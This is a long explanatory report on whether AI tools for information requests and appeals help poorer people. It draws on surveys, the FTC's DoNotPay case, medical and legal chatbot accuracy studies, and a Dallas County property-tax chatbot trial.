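Officials in several countries report that AI now writes many of the information requests they receive. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for privacy and freedom of information, published advice for public bodies on handling them. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) describes requests growing in number and complexity, and says some of them misquote the law. In the United States, FOIA staff who contributed to the Advisory Committee's work also reported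 more complex and AI-generated requests, and asked for better technology to handle them.

The broadest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). The researchers searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. They found 84, in services ranging from tax objections to records requests. In 87% of these cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Officials made the link to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

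These accounts are probably right that people use AI for requests, but they don't show how many extra requests AI has caused. Officials recognise AI by its style, so they may notice every long AI-written request but miss short, plain ones. Some of the surges also began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about cause or size, and they probably missed surges that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

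In response, public bodies have mostly issued advice or tightened existing rules. The ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* tells staff to politely correct people who misunderstand the law, to ask for clarification when AI has made a request hard to follow, and to remember their duty to help requesters. It also mentions the cost limit, which lets a public body refuse a request that would take too much work. Australia has considered bringing back fees. According to Ground News' *B.C. FOI complaints surge as AI tools drive more review requests*, a summary of local reporting, the government of British Columbia, Canada, introduced a bill to manage the number of requests, and critics say the bill gives officials too much freedom to reject them.

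Stricter rules on access requests can affect people they were not meant for. In March 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of someone who had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and requested their data 13 days later. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) allows a company to refuse an access request made solely to claim compensation afterwards. A person contesting a decision has a legitimate reason to request their data, but may now have to justify their motives first.

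Short deadlines for replying are a bigger obstacle for people without staff. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) describes a letter the Archive received from the US Department of Energy in August 2025. The department had found 92,823 pages that matched the Archive's request, and it would treat the request as withdrawn unless the Archive narrowed it within three business days. A research organisation that regularly files requests can meet that deadline, but someone who opens their letters once a week would lose their place in the queue.

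### A shorter path or a longer queue

Making requests easier helps people who would otherwise have asked badly or not at all. In 2025, US agencies closed 9% of requests, about 150,000, because they were improper or did not describe the records clearly. A good tool could prevent many of these failures by asking for the right details and sending the request to the right office. That may determine whether people see their file when their language or schooling makes an official letter hard to write.

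But every additional request lengthens everyone else's wait unless agencies can answer more of them. At the pace agencies worked in 2024, the backlog at the end of that year would have taken about 65 days to clear. A year later it would have taken about 76. Those 11 extra days may use up the time that someone with a 60-day appeal deadline has left to write, though they hardly matter to a business collecting contracts to resell. Longer queues therefore hurt people contesting a decision more than bulk requesters, especially those without income or savings.

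The balance depends mainly on what the tool asks for. Many agencies handle simple requests separately, so a tool that asks only for a person's own file, with proof of identity, should add little to anyone's wait. A chatbot that drafts three pages demanding "all records" relating to a decision may push the request into the complex queue, where it takes up staff time that other people need. People mostly use general chatbots, and officials' complaints about long requests that misquote the law suggest that these chatbots often make broad requests like this. On present evidence, making requests easier probably helps an individual poorer person who gets a narrow one in early, but does little for poorer people as a group while staff numbers fall.

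An agency can make most of these requests unnecessary by sending the data and the rule with the decision. HMRC could have told Maria that it had no passport records for journeys across the Irish land border, and Chicago could print the street-cleaning schedule on the ticket. British Columbia's information commissioner, Michael Harvey, argues for "transparency by default" as the way to reduce requests.

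## Using AI to understand a decision and write an appeal

People usually start by giving an AI appeal tool their denial letter, which rarely contains everything an appeal needs. In an invented example, a warehouse worker with private US insurance has back pain, and her doctor asks the insurer to approve an MRI scan. The insurer refuses in a letter dated 2 November 2026, which reaches her on 9 November. The only reason it gives is that her records "do not show six weeks of conservative therapy". It also names an imaging guideline and gives her 180 days from receipt to appeal. She has had seven weeks of physiotherapy, but she paid cash at a clinic that never sent its notes to her doctor.

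### From the letter to a draft

| Step | What the tool does | What the worker supplies or judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the notice | Turns photographs into text and picks out the reason, the guideline and the reference numbers | Every page, and a check that the numbers are right |
| Plain words | Explains that "conservative therapy" means treatment such as physiotherapy or painkillers, tried before surgery | Whether the insurer's reason is true |
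| Deadline | Counts 180 days from 9 November and gets 8 May 2027 | The day the letter arrived, and whether the scan is urgent |
| Matching facts to policy | Compares her treatment with each condition in the guideline | The guideline itself and the dates of her treatment |
| Missing evidence | Lists documents that would prove the seven weeks and drafts a request to the clinic | The clinic's notes |
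| Drafting | Writes a letter that answers the insurer's reason | A check of every statement, her signature and proof of sending |

What she should do depends mostly on whether the insurer's reason is true. If she had done only two weeks of physiotherapy, an appeal would probably fail, and she would do better to finish the treatment and have her doctor ask again. Here she had done the required physiotherapy, but the insurer's records didn't show it. A tool can find that out only if it asks where she was treated or she mentions the clinic. Otherwise it may write a fluent letter about how much she needs the scan without addressing the insurer's reason. Her doctor might also get the scan approved by resubmitting the request with the clinic's notes, so the best advice may be not to appeal yet.

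A chatbot may also misstate the insurer's guideline. If it searches the web, it may find the right document, an old version or another insurer's rules. Without a search, it may reconstruct the conditions from its training data and get one wrong. The worker can avoid these errors by asking the insurer for the exact text.

Benefit letters raise the same problem. California counties must send a notice explaining the legal basis for a decision on food benefits, and that notice is often the only public justification, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). People interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) were frustrated by having to decipher letters about food benefit decisions. They imagined asking an AI tool about their own circumstances, such as how Medicaid might affect their food benefits and which document to send.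 A tool can simplify the official language, but if the agency leaves out its calculation, the tool can only guess at it.

### Kinds of tool and what they cost

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do everything in the middle column of the table. Their basic versions are free, and subscriptions typically cost about $20 a month. Paying can change the kind of answer people get. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on the problems underlying 65 court cases about people who gave legal advice without a licence. Anthropic's top paid model, Claude Fable 5, gave advice on the user's specific situation more often than its free one, Claude Haiku 4.5, by 35.6 percentage points.

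Price may not be the cause of this difference, because Anthropic had dropped an instruction to avoid giving specific legal advice before it released the newer model, and the two models also differ in other ways. Still, in July 2026 free users were more likely than subscribers to get general information rather than a plan.

Free tools from nonprofits usually do one job. ProPublica's Claim File Helper, for example, writes a request for an insurer's records, but the patient must write the appeal. Escher and colleagues mention pilots that help people clear criminal records, a task with a straightforward goal and procedure and less room for error. The warehouse worker would need a tool like Claim File Helper to request records and something else to write the appeal.

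Claimable, a US company that writes appeals for patients refused a medicine, charged about $40 per appeal in 2025. That is little compared with the price of many drugs, but a fee matters more when the sum in dispute is small. DoNotPay, a subscription service, charged $36 every two months. If the Chicago driver with the wrong $60 ticket had paid that to contest it, the fee and half an hour of lost pay would have come to about $45. The driver would have needed a 76% chance of winning to break even, compared with 16% with a free tool.

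AI agents can also file the appeal, as Pine AI advertises for Chicago tickets. This helps people who would write a letter but never send it. However, the agent submits statements in the user's name, perhaps through the user's login. If it enters seven weeks of physiotherapy as eight, the insurer will blame the patient for the mismatch with the clinic's notes.

Companies' success rates are hard to interpret. Claimable said in 2025 that about 80% of its appeals succeeded. That is well above the 43% for Marketplace prior authorization in 2025, but close to the 80.7% for Medicare Advantage in 2024, where most patients and doctors presumably did not use Claimable. To judge the tool's effect, we would need to know how often similar patients, refused the same medicine by the same insurer, win without the tool. A company can also raise its rate by accepting only promising cases or by relying on customers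 to report results. Even an accurate rate would show nothing about the wealth gap unless it were broken down by income.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay started in Britain in 2015 as a chatbot for parking tickets. By 2023 it was selling Americans a subscription that covered speeding tickets, insurance claims, divorce settlements and small claims lawsuits, and calling itself "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against it.

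According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service asked users for very few facts. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault only had to describe it in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the person typed. The service produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. Subscribers complained that the service had not asked for relevant information and had produced documents they could not use.

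The FTC also alleged that employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and that the company had not hired lawyers to do so. None of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current body of US law. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times comparing the service favourably with human lawyers, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

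The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, had already tried to stop the advertising. It opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" claim, but the company kept using it. After the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, DoNotPay replied that it had removed the claim, but the FTC found it in the company's app store listings that November.

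The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, enough to refund about 5,400 two-month subscriptions, and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It bars the company from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

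The order regulates what the company advertises more than what its software writes. In its letters to public commenters, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the FTC declined requests to require warnings about inaccurate advice, outside audits and limits on collecting data, because it considered the order's evidence requirement sufficient. The order binds only DoNotPay, so it does not directly benefit competitors' customers. The complaint does not report how many parking or insurance appeals succeeded, so the case is good evidence of unsupported advertising but weak evidence about whether DoNotPay's letters worked.

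### How accurate the tools are, and how well people use them

A chatbot that gives good answers in a test may still not help the person using it. The Dallas County experiment measures this directly for property tax. Otherwise the most informative trial is medical. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, and asked them what might be wrong in invented medical scenarios and where to seek care.

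When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people without an assigned chatbot did better than those with one. The groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek care.

The problem was partly what people told the chatbot and partly what they took from its answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out relevant symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

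Those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Unlike a patient, someone appealing a decision can also photograph the letter and give the chatbot the exact reason for the refusal. But the letter won't include the physiotherapy that the warehouse worker paid for in cash, so she has to think to mention it, as the patients did with their symptoms.

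Smaller studies suggest that people often leave out legal facts too. In a pilot for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details and non-law students 68.1%, although their descriptions were of similar length. In *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 people sent legal questions to GPT-4 through Frank Bold, a Czech legal organisation, and about 70% of the 3,847 questions contained no facts of the case. However, about 65% of the questions asked for general information, which often requires no facts.

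Four lawyers who each reviewed ten conversations for Escher and colleagues thought that the chatbots were bad at asking for missing facts. Some chatbots did not ask people hurt in car accidents about neurological injuries, though clients tend to mention only broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. One lawyer said it was most important to understand the owner's finances first, since it might be better to delay the sale and sell the house privately. Other chatbots listed immigration forms that would not have made up a complete application. The lawyers did like some things, such as encouragement to seek help and lists of resources.

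Chatbots also recommend professional help less often as a conversation continues. In the typical model, the share of replies that referred users to a lawyer or legal aid fell by about 13 percentage points between the first reply and the second.

The lawyers judged the chatbots by the standards of competent legal practice, but many poorer people would otherwise have no help at all. Escher and colleagues reply that nobody should assume a chatbot is better than no help. They are right that bad advice can be worse than none in immigration cases, where a mistake can lead to deportation. A driver who sends a weak letter about a parking ticket risks much less, usually some time and the fine they already faced. The study did not test chatbots on fines, home values, benefits or insurance denials, so it provides little evidence of how often they make mistakes in those areas.

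The insurance evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested how well three models wrote requests for insurers' approval when given complete patient scenarios. The models reproduced diagnosis codes, doses and past treatments almost perfectly, but some were better than others at anticipating the insurer's objections. That skill matters less in an appeal, because the insurer has already stated its objection. However, the scenarios included the patient's history, which is often the hardest part for a patient to assemble.

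How good an appeal letter needs to be depends on who reads it. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) points out that some reviewers barely consider appeal letters, so a generic or inaccurate one does no harm, but that accuracy becomes critical in dire cases. When the reviewer is inattentive, a free chatbot's letter may therefore do nearly as well as a lawyer's, and most of the benefit comes from filing at all. Richer people may keep an advantage in disputes where a specialist's careful letter can change the result.

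### Who uses AI

Bailey's *Who Benefits From AI?* (2026) reports that 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% of those in households earning under $25,000. The figures come from a June 2025 survey that sampled about 30,000 households, released in the Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026).

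| Analysis of the survey | Under $25,000 | $150,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey | 42% | 77% |
| USAFacts | 40.2% | 76.7% |
| Ford and Ford | 39.2% | 76.3% |

*How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts) and *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) used the same survey. The gap is 35 to 37 percentage points in all three analyses, and the small differences probably come from how each one treated missing answers.

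But the survey asked whether anyone in the household had used AI for any of seven purposes, not whether the adult had personally used it, so a parent counts if a teenager used a chatbot for homework. Richer households tend to have more members, so the gap in personal use may be smaller. Only 4.5% of adults said their household had used AI for a task they would otherwise have hired someone to do, the use closest to replacing a paid adviser. The data are also almost a year and a half old, and use has probably grown since.

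The education gap was larger, with household use ranging from 29.6% for adults who had not finished high school to 74.9% for those with a bachelor's degree. Education still mattered after Ford and Ford adjusted for income, age and other characteristics. Among households that already used AI, those with more education used it for more purposes, while income made little difference. This suggests that price is not the main obstacle once people have started. About a third of the non-users who gave a clear answer had deliberately opted out of AI, so a free tool may not interest them.

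In March 2026, 46% of US workers with at least a bachelor's degree used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with a high school diploma or less, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). These are the skills most relevant to a denial letter. Part of the gap comes from the jobs people do, but practice at work probably helps people use AI at home.

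Far fewer people use AI for an actual dispute. In a UK survey for JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 people reported a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that only 6% had used a chatbot and nothing else. So far, people seem to use chatbots mostly alongside other help, including to check what a lawyer has said. Chatbots may not yet reach many people who have no other help.

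Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) suggest the opposite. The CFPB forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies and publishes many of them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looked for signs of AI writing in 687,241 of these complaints. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by the third quarter of 2024, AI had helped write about 19.9% of complaints from areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% from areas with more.

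Both findings can be right, because the Census survey covers everyone, while the complaints data cover only people who had already decided to complain. Less educated people may use AI less in general but turn to it readily when they have to write to a bank. The complaints data compare areas rather than individuals, so the people using AI in less educated areas may be the more educated residents. Some complaints may also come from credit repair firms that write in bulk for clients. Still, the complaints data are the best sign so far that people who need help with writing will use AI to get it.

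### Language, disability, phones and privacy

Chatbots can be especially useful to people who struggle with official letters for reasons other than schooling. A Spanish speaker can photograph a letter in English and get an explanation in Spanish within a minute, without waiting for a relative to translate it. But they cannot easily check the English appeal that the tool writes. They would catch many errors by using a second tool to translate the draft back into Spanish, if they think to do it. That check won't help them if an official phones with a question in English.

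AI tools can help disabled people by reading letters aloud, taking dictation and breaking long forms into short questions. They help less when someone can't face opening the letter, as may happen with severe depression. A polished appeal letter might count against a claimant whose case is based on difficulty reading or writing, if the official doesn't realise that software wrote it.

Many poorer people go online only through a phone. A phone works well for photographing a letter and asking an AI about it, but it is awkward for reading a 40-page medical policy or combining a clinic's notes into one file. Someone may get a good draft on a phone and then fail to submit it with the evidence.

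AI's writing style could help an appeal if the organisation also uses AI to decide. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), AI models chose remedies for real CFPB complaints and were slightly more generous when a complaint was written in the style of an older, college-educated or higher-status person. A tool that rewrites everyone's complaint in that style might remove the small disadvantage other people face. However, rewording the same complaint often changed the monetary decision anyway, so two equally polished letters could get different results.

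Sharing personal information with a chatbot is riskier for some people than others. The warehouse worker's letter contains her diagnosis and insurance number. US health privacy law covers her insurer and doctor, but generally not a chatbot she chooses to use, and her conversation with it isn't confidential in the way a conversation with a lawyer is. Escher and colleagues found that six models' responses included direct questions about whether the user or a relative had been deported before. In Chicago, fear of immigration enforcement may already keep some drivers from contesting tickets, and a question like that could also deter them from using the tool. Users can reduce the risk by covering names and reference numbers before they photograph a letter, then adding them to the draft by hand.

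### Does AI even out the skill gap?

The best evidence that AI narrows differences in skill is the Argentine experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In late 2025, 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, with a report containing text, a table and a figure. They had to work out the cause and write a reply proposing a solution. A random half could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The task is a lot like answering a denial letter, which also involves finding the point in a document and writing a reasoned response.

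Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a post-secondary degree outscored the others by 0.548 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely scores vary. Access to the AI assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers loaded the report into the assistant, offered participants a tutorial and paid them for good answers. The report contained everything they needed, whereas the warehouse worker's key fact was in a clinic's notes. Participants also needed a computer, which excluded people who had only a phone. The score measured the quality of a reply, not whether anyone accepted it.

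The two groups were also almost equally likely to use the assistant, at 81% and 86%. In the Census survey, by contrast, 46% of high school graduates and 75% of college graduates reported household use of AI. The experiment's results allow a rough estimate of how such unequal use would change the skill gap. Using the assistant raised scores by about 1.8 standard deviations for the less educated and 1.2 for the more educated, after adjusting for people who ignored it and for people not given it who secretly used AI. If the two groups used it at the Census rates, their average gains would be about 0.82 and 0.88, and the skill gap would grow slightly, from 0.55 to 0.61.

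The calculation is rough. The Census rates group households by the education of the adult who answered and count use by anyone in the household for any purpose, and Argentine results may not carry over to the United States. Still, the calculation suggests that the skill gap narrows only if less educated people use the tool at least about two-thirds as often as more educated people. Rates of 46% and 75% fall just short of that ratio. If people with a dispute behave more like those who complained to the CFPB, the ratio is well above two-thirds. The researchers warn that unequal adoption could weaken or reverse the equalising effect.

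After the task, everyone had to explain the cause of the problem to the boss and answer two questions about the report without the assistant. The less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, so writing with the assistant did not seem to stop them understanding the material. But they scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated group. An appellant is in a similar position when a hearing officer asks about a letter that a chatbot wrote.

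## Testing an AI assistant: the Dallas County property tax experiment

The Argentine participants wrote to an imaginary boss, so their scores don't show whether someone with an AI assistant would file a real appeal. In May 2026 economists tested this with homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, who could lower their property tax by disputing the official estimate of their home's value.

### How a county values a home

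Property tax is a percentage of a home's market value, but a home has a known price only when someone buys it, so officials have to estimate its value the rest of the time. In Texas, appraisal districts do this through mass appraisal. They apply one formula to thousands of homes, using records such as size, age, location and recent sales nearby, usually without sending anyone to look inside.

*Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) describes how Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, values property. Each April the assessor's office values every property with a proprietary formula and adjusts for price trends. State analysts compare the results with the previous year's sales and ask for changes if the two don't fit. They judge the values as a set, so one house's value can be badly wrong and still pass. Officials approve the values, but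 a computer largely produces them, so they are automated decisions in much the same way as camera fines.

A formula cannot detect a cracked foundation, and its errors can follow a pattern. Avenancio-León and Howard attribute the extra tax burden on Black and Hispanic residents to assessments that reflect differences between neighbourhoods less than sale prices do. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials often value cheap homes at a higher percentage of their true worth than expensive ones, according to the county treasurer's office. AEI's *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* argues that predictive models could make the tax fairer and help small municipalities that cannot afford enough assessors, but a better model would still need a way to correct its mistakes.

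These mistakes cost owners money. The average Dallas County household paid 2.01% of its home's value in property tax in 2020. At that rate, if the district overvalued a $300,000 home by 10%, the owner would pay about $600 a year too much.

### How an owner protests

The Dallas Central Appraisal District sends each owner a proposed value in the spring. In 2026 owners had from 15 April to 15 May to file an appeal, which Texans call a protest. Owners can file for free online or by mail. They submit evidence, such as lower sale prices of similar homes nearby, and this usually opens a negotiation with the district. They can also hire an agent to do all of this.

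*My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) reports that 8.40% of households protested on their own in 2020 and 8.42% used an agent. About 70% of those who protested on their own got the value lowered. The average saving was $485 in the first year, or 8.2% of the average bill. A protest takes less money than the $367 court fee over a Chicago parking ticket and less time than months of arguing with an insurer. Five in six households still didn't file, despite the good odds.

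### Who protests, and how much the savings explain

| Value of the home | Year | Households that protested |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 2020 | 8.9% |
| $200,000–$249,999 | 2021 | 8% |
| Over $500,000 | 2020 | 42.0% |
| Over $1.9 million (the richest 1%) | 2021 | 49% |

The figures come from two different years, but they suggest that filing rates hardly change with value among cheaper homes, then rise steeply somewhere between $250,000 and $500,000.

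Owners of expensive homes have more to gain from protesting. Texas caps the taxed value of a main home, and a small reduction to a value above the cap saves nothing. Nathan and colleagues compared households on either side of the cap and estimated that each extra $100 of savings raised the chance of protesting by 2.14 percentage points. In the later savings experiment, Holz and colleagues estimated an increase of 1.3 points.

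By a rough calculation, much of the 41-point filing gap between the two groups probably comes from the money at stake. Owners of homes worth $200,000–$249,999 saved $322 on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Tax Avoidance By the Wealthy Contagious?*. At a 2.01% tax rate, the bill on a $1.9 million home is about $38,000, and an 8.2% saving would be about $3,100, or roughly $2,800 more. If each extra $100 raises filing by 1.3 points, that difference would raise it by about 36 points. The higher estimate, 2.14 points per $100, would give 60 points, more than the whole gap, so the relationship must weaken as the sums grow. A tool that only makes filing easier would not close the part of the gap that comes from the money at stake.

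Learning about other people's appeals had no such effect. When Holz and colleagues told homeowners how often the richest 1% file, they thought the system was less fair but were no more likely to file themselves. Telling homeowners how often neighbours in similar homes filed made no difference either. Most of the 84 experts the researchers consulted had predicted that both kinds of information would raise filing.

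### Racial gaps in filing and in winning

Among Dallas County homes of similar value, Hispanic households were significantly less likely than white households to protest, so differences in savings cannot fully explain the gap. In the Indianapolis experiment, Black and Hispanic homeowners who received no help were 1.2 percentage points, or 16%, less likely to appeal than other homeowners. They were more likely to want to appeal and expected larger savings, but only 40% of them knew they could appeal, compared with 64% of other homeowners.

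The researchers randomly gave some homeowners accurate figures on the average savings, others the figures and a step-by-step guide, and a third group the figures, the guide and insurance that paid out if they appealed and the county cut their tax by less than $75. Black and Hispanic homeowners did not respond to the savings figures, but the insurance raised their filing rate by 14.4 percentage points compared with the guide. Other homeowners responded to the figures but not the insurance. According to the researchers, Black and Hispanic homeowners expected the county to treat them unfairly, so the average savings meant little to them, while the insurance payment did not depend on the county being fair.

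Their expectation may have been correct. Filing rose in both groups, but only the non-minority homeowners won more reductions. In a second experiment, Holz and colleagues sent county assessors requests for help with an appeal and found that assessors were less likely to answer minority homeowners. The gap remained when the requests mentioned evidence, such as a recent appraisal. Minority homeowners had less experience with appeals, so weaker evidence might explain some of the difference in reductions, but it would not explain why assessors answered them less often.

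An AI tool can inform people of their right to appeal and help them find evidence, which would address the gap in knowledge, but it can't make an assessor respond. If these results hold elsewhere, such a tool could close the racial gap in filing appeals but still leave a gap in corrections.

### What a letter achieved before AI

Nathan and colleagues had already shown that simple help leads more homeowners to file protests. In 2020 they mailed letters to 50,394 Dallas County households and compared them with about 28,000 that got none. A basic letter explained step by step how to protest. A fuller letter also helped with the hardest part, making the argument. It described a similar home nearby that had recently sold for less than the district's valuation of the recipient's home, in wording the owner could copy onto the form.

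The fuller letter raised the filing rate by 3.51 percentage points, from 8.67%, and by an estimated 4.98 points among households that received and read it. Since $100 of extra savings raised filing by 2.14 points, the letter had the same effect as about $233 of extra savings (4.98 ÷ 2.14 × $100). The researchers treat this as a minimum estimate of the burden of filing on a household, because the letter didn't remove all of it. A burden of that size would offset most of the gain for an owner expecting to save $322, but little of it for an owner expecting to save $3,100.

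### The 2026 trial

The AI trial built on this work. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) sent postcards to households that could legally lower their tax by appealing. Holz registered the trial with a planned sample of 61,474 households, of which 45,200 would get a postcard and 16,274 would not. The postcard led to a website with information about the household's property, filing instructions and evidence to support an appeal. For half of the households that got a postcard, the website also had an AI chatbot. Half of those got a more human-like chatbot called Marina, and the rest got a plainer one called TaxBot.

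The postcards were due to arrive around the middle of the filing period, leaving owners about two weeks to file. The researchers planned to leave out anyone who had moved, or who had already filed or hired an agent by then. They ended up with 645 households.

Of the households with the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. The share that filed without an agent was 41.4% with the plain website and 50.5% with the chatbot, a rise of 9.1 points. According to a land-tax wiki's summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, which matches the paper's abstract on the figures above, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the chatbot had no effect. The sample size gives a similar result. With about 320 households in each half, the margin of error is close to 8 points either way, so the chatbot very probably raised filing, but the true effect could be as small as 1 point or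 as large as 17.

The outcome also counts only households that filed without an agent. If the chatbot persuaded some owners to file themselves instead of paying an agent, they saved a fee but added no appeals, so the increase in all appeals could be smaller than 9.1 points.

The wiki summary describes the chatbot's effect as nearly double that of the mailed guide. This comparison is misleading because the two studies measured different things.

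| | Mailed guide, 2020 | Chatbot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Households studied | Those the researchers chose to mail | Those that responded to a postcard |
| Compared with | No letter | The same website without a chatbot |
| Filing rate without it | 8.67% | 41.4% |
| Rise in filing | 3.51 points | 9.1 points |
| Extra appeals per 1,000 households mailed | About 35 | About 1 |

The last row divides the extra appeals by everyone who was sent something. The chatbot led to about 29 more appeals among some 22,600 households sent a postcard for that version of the site. The letter reached many more people because they didn't have to visit a website. The chatbot's figure covers only what it added to a site that already contained a guide and evidence, so it understates the combined effect of the website and chatbot. But even if none of the 645 households would have filed without the postcard, the roughly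 300 that did file would have raised the filing rate of the invited households by only about 0.7 points, which would hardly change a gap of 41 points, whichever group gained more.

### How the chatbot helped

Both versions of the website had the facts, instructions and evidence, so whatever the chatbot added must have come from helping people use them. Holz and colleagues analysed people's clicks and their messages to the chatbot, and concluded that it mainly helped them exercise judgement. According to the wiki summary, people asked for help with questions such as which nearby homes best supported their case, more than with the mechanics of filing.

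Choosing evidence is difficult for a homeowner. A list of recent sales might include one house that is smaller, one with a new kitchen and one that sold for more than the owner's proposed value. Attaching all three weakens the case. A chatbot can point out that only similar homes that sold for less are useful, and that an owner with a leaking roof should add photographs and a repair quote.

People with the chatbot spent 17.3 minutes on the site, compared with 12.1 for the others, and were more likely to upload their own evidence instead of relying only on the site's ready-made comparison reports. This fits the researchers' account, but it is weaker evidence than the rise in filing. They randomly assigned access to the chatbot but not the kind of help it gave, so they could not test whether advice on evidence led people to file.

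Stronger evidence should also help people win. An owner who chose comparisons carefully can defend them if the district disputes them, while one who copied a ready-made report may struggle to.

### Did the chatbot widen the gap?

Filing rose less among homeowners with less education, owners of cheaper homes, and racial or ethnic minorities, according to the wiki summary. Holz and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing disparities". In a passage quoted in the summary, they describe the differences as "large in magnitude but imprecisely estimated and therefore not always statistically significant".

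"Suggestive" here means that the results lean one way but chance could easily have produced at least some of them. If the sample were split evenly between owners of cheaper and more expensive homes, the chatbot's effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 15 points to be statistically significant, which is more than its average effect. If the true difference were 9 points, a trial would need about 3,800 households to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

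The researchers rely partly on all three comparisons pointing the same way, which would be more persuasive if the comparisons were independent. Less educated and minority homeowners both tend to own cheaper homes, so the same households appear in the group that fares worse in each comparison. One unlucky draw of households could therefore skew all three. The registration named income and Hispanic ethnicity as comparisons of interest, and home value is a reasonable substitute for income, but it did not mention education.

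The widening could also be real without being the chatbot's fault. According to the registration, the chatbot might help households work out whether filing was worthwhile that year. An owner who stands to save $80 may be well advised not to file. Even a tool that judged each case perfectly would bring in more appeals from expensive homes, so sound advice would widen the gaps in both filing and money. Owners of cheap, overvalued homes who didn't file would still pay too much.

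The chatbot may also have favoured people who were better able to use its advice. Choosing between comparisons and uploading photographs takes some confidence with documents, and people in the medical chatbot trial often left out facts that the model needed. However, the abstract does not report how the conversations differed between groups.

Neither group's result is good evidence about the people who didn't respond. The 645 households were about 1.4% of those invited, and even those without a chatbot filed at about five times the county's usual rate. These households may not have been regular filers, though. The volunteers in the earlier savings experiment also filed far more often than the public, but only about 9% of them had protested the year before, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

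The trial therefore compares richer and poorer people who were all interested in appealing. The income gap in AI use suggests that the poorer owners who ignored the postcard are also less likely to use a chatbot. If so, offering one to the whole county would have a more unequal effect than it had among volunteers.

An AI appeal tool is more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it when owners have to find the tool themselves, though this trial alone is weak evidence for that. According to the abstract, filing rose among disadvantaged households, but by less than among others. If disadvantaged households started from a low enough rate, the ratio between the two groups' filing rates could have narrowed even as the difference grew.

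### Filing without winning

Neither the abstract, published in August 2026, nor the wiki summary reports whether the appeals succeeded. The filing period had closed only three months earlier, and in 2020 some Dallas protests were still unresolved in November, so complete results for 2026 may not have existed yet.

The chatbot led to 9.1 more filings per 100 households, which would mean about six more reductions if the extra appeals succeeded as often as those in 2020. The success rate could be lower, because people who file only after encouragement may have weaker cases. It could also be higher if the chatbot improved the evidence in appeals that owners would have filed anyway. Success rates by race are especially worth waiting for, because the extra appeals in Indianapolis brought reductions only for some homeowners.

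### Homeowners who use their own chatbot

Most owners won't see a chatbot built for their county, but many already use general AI tools. In a survey connected with the trial, 40.0% of Texas homeowners who had filed without an agent had used one, such as ChatGPT, according to the wiki summary. It is not clear whether all of them used it for the appeal.

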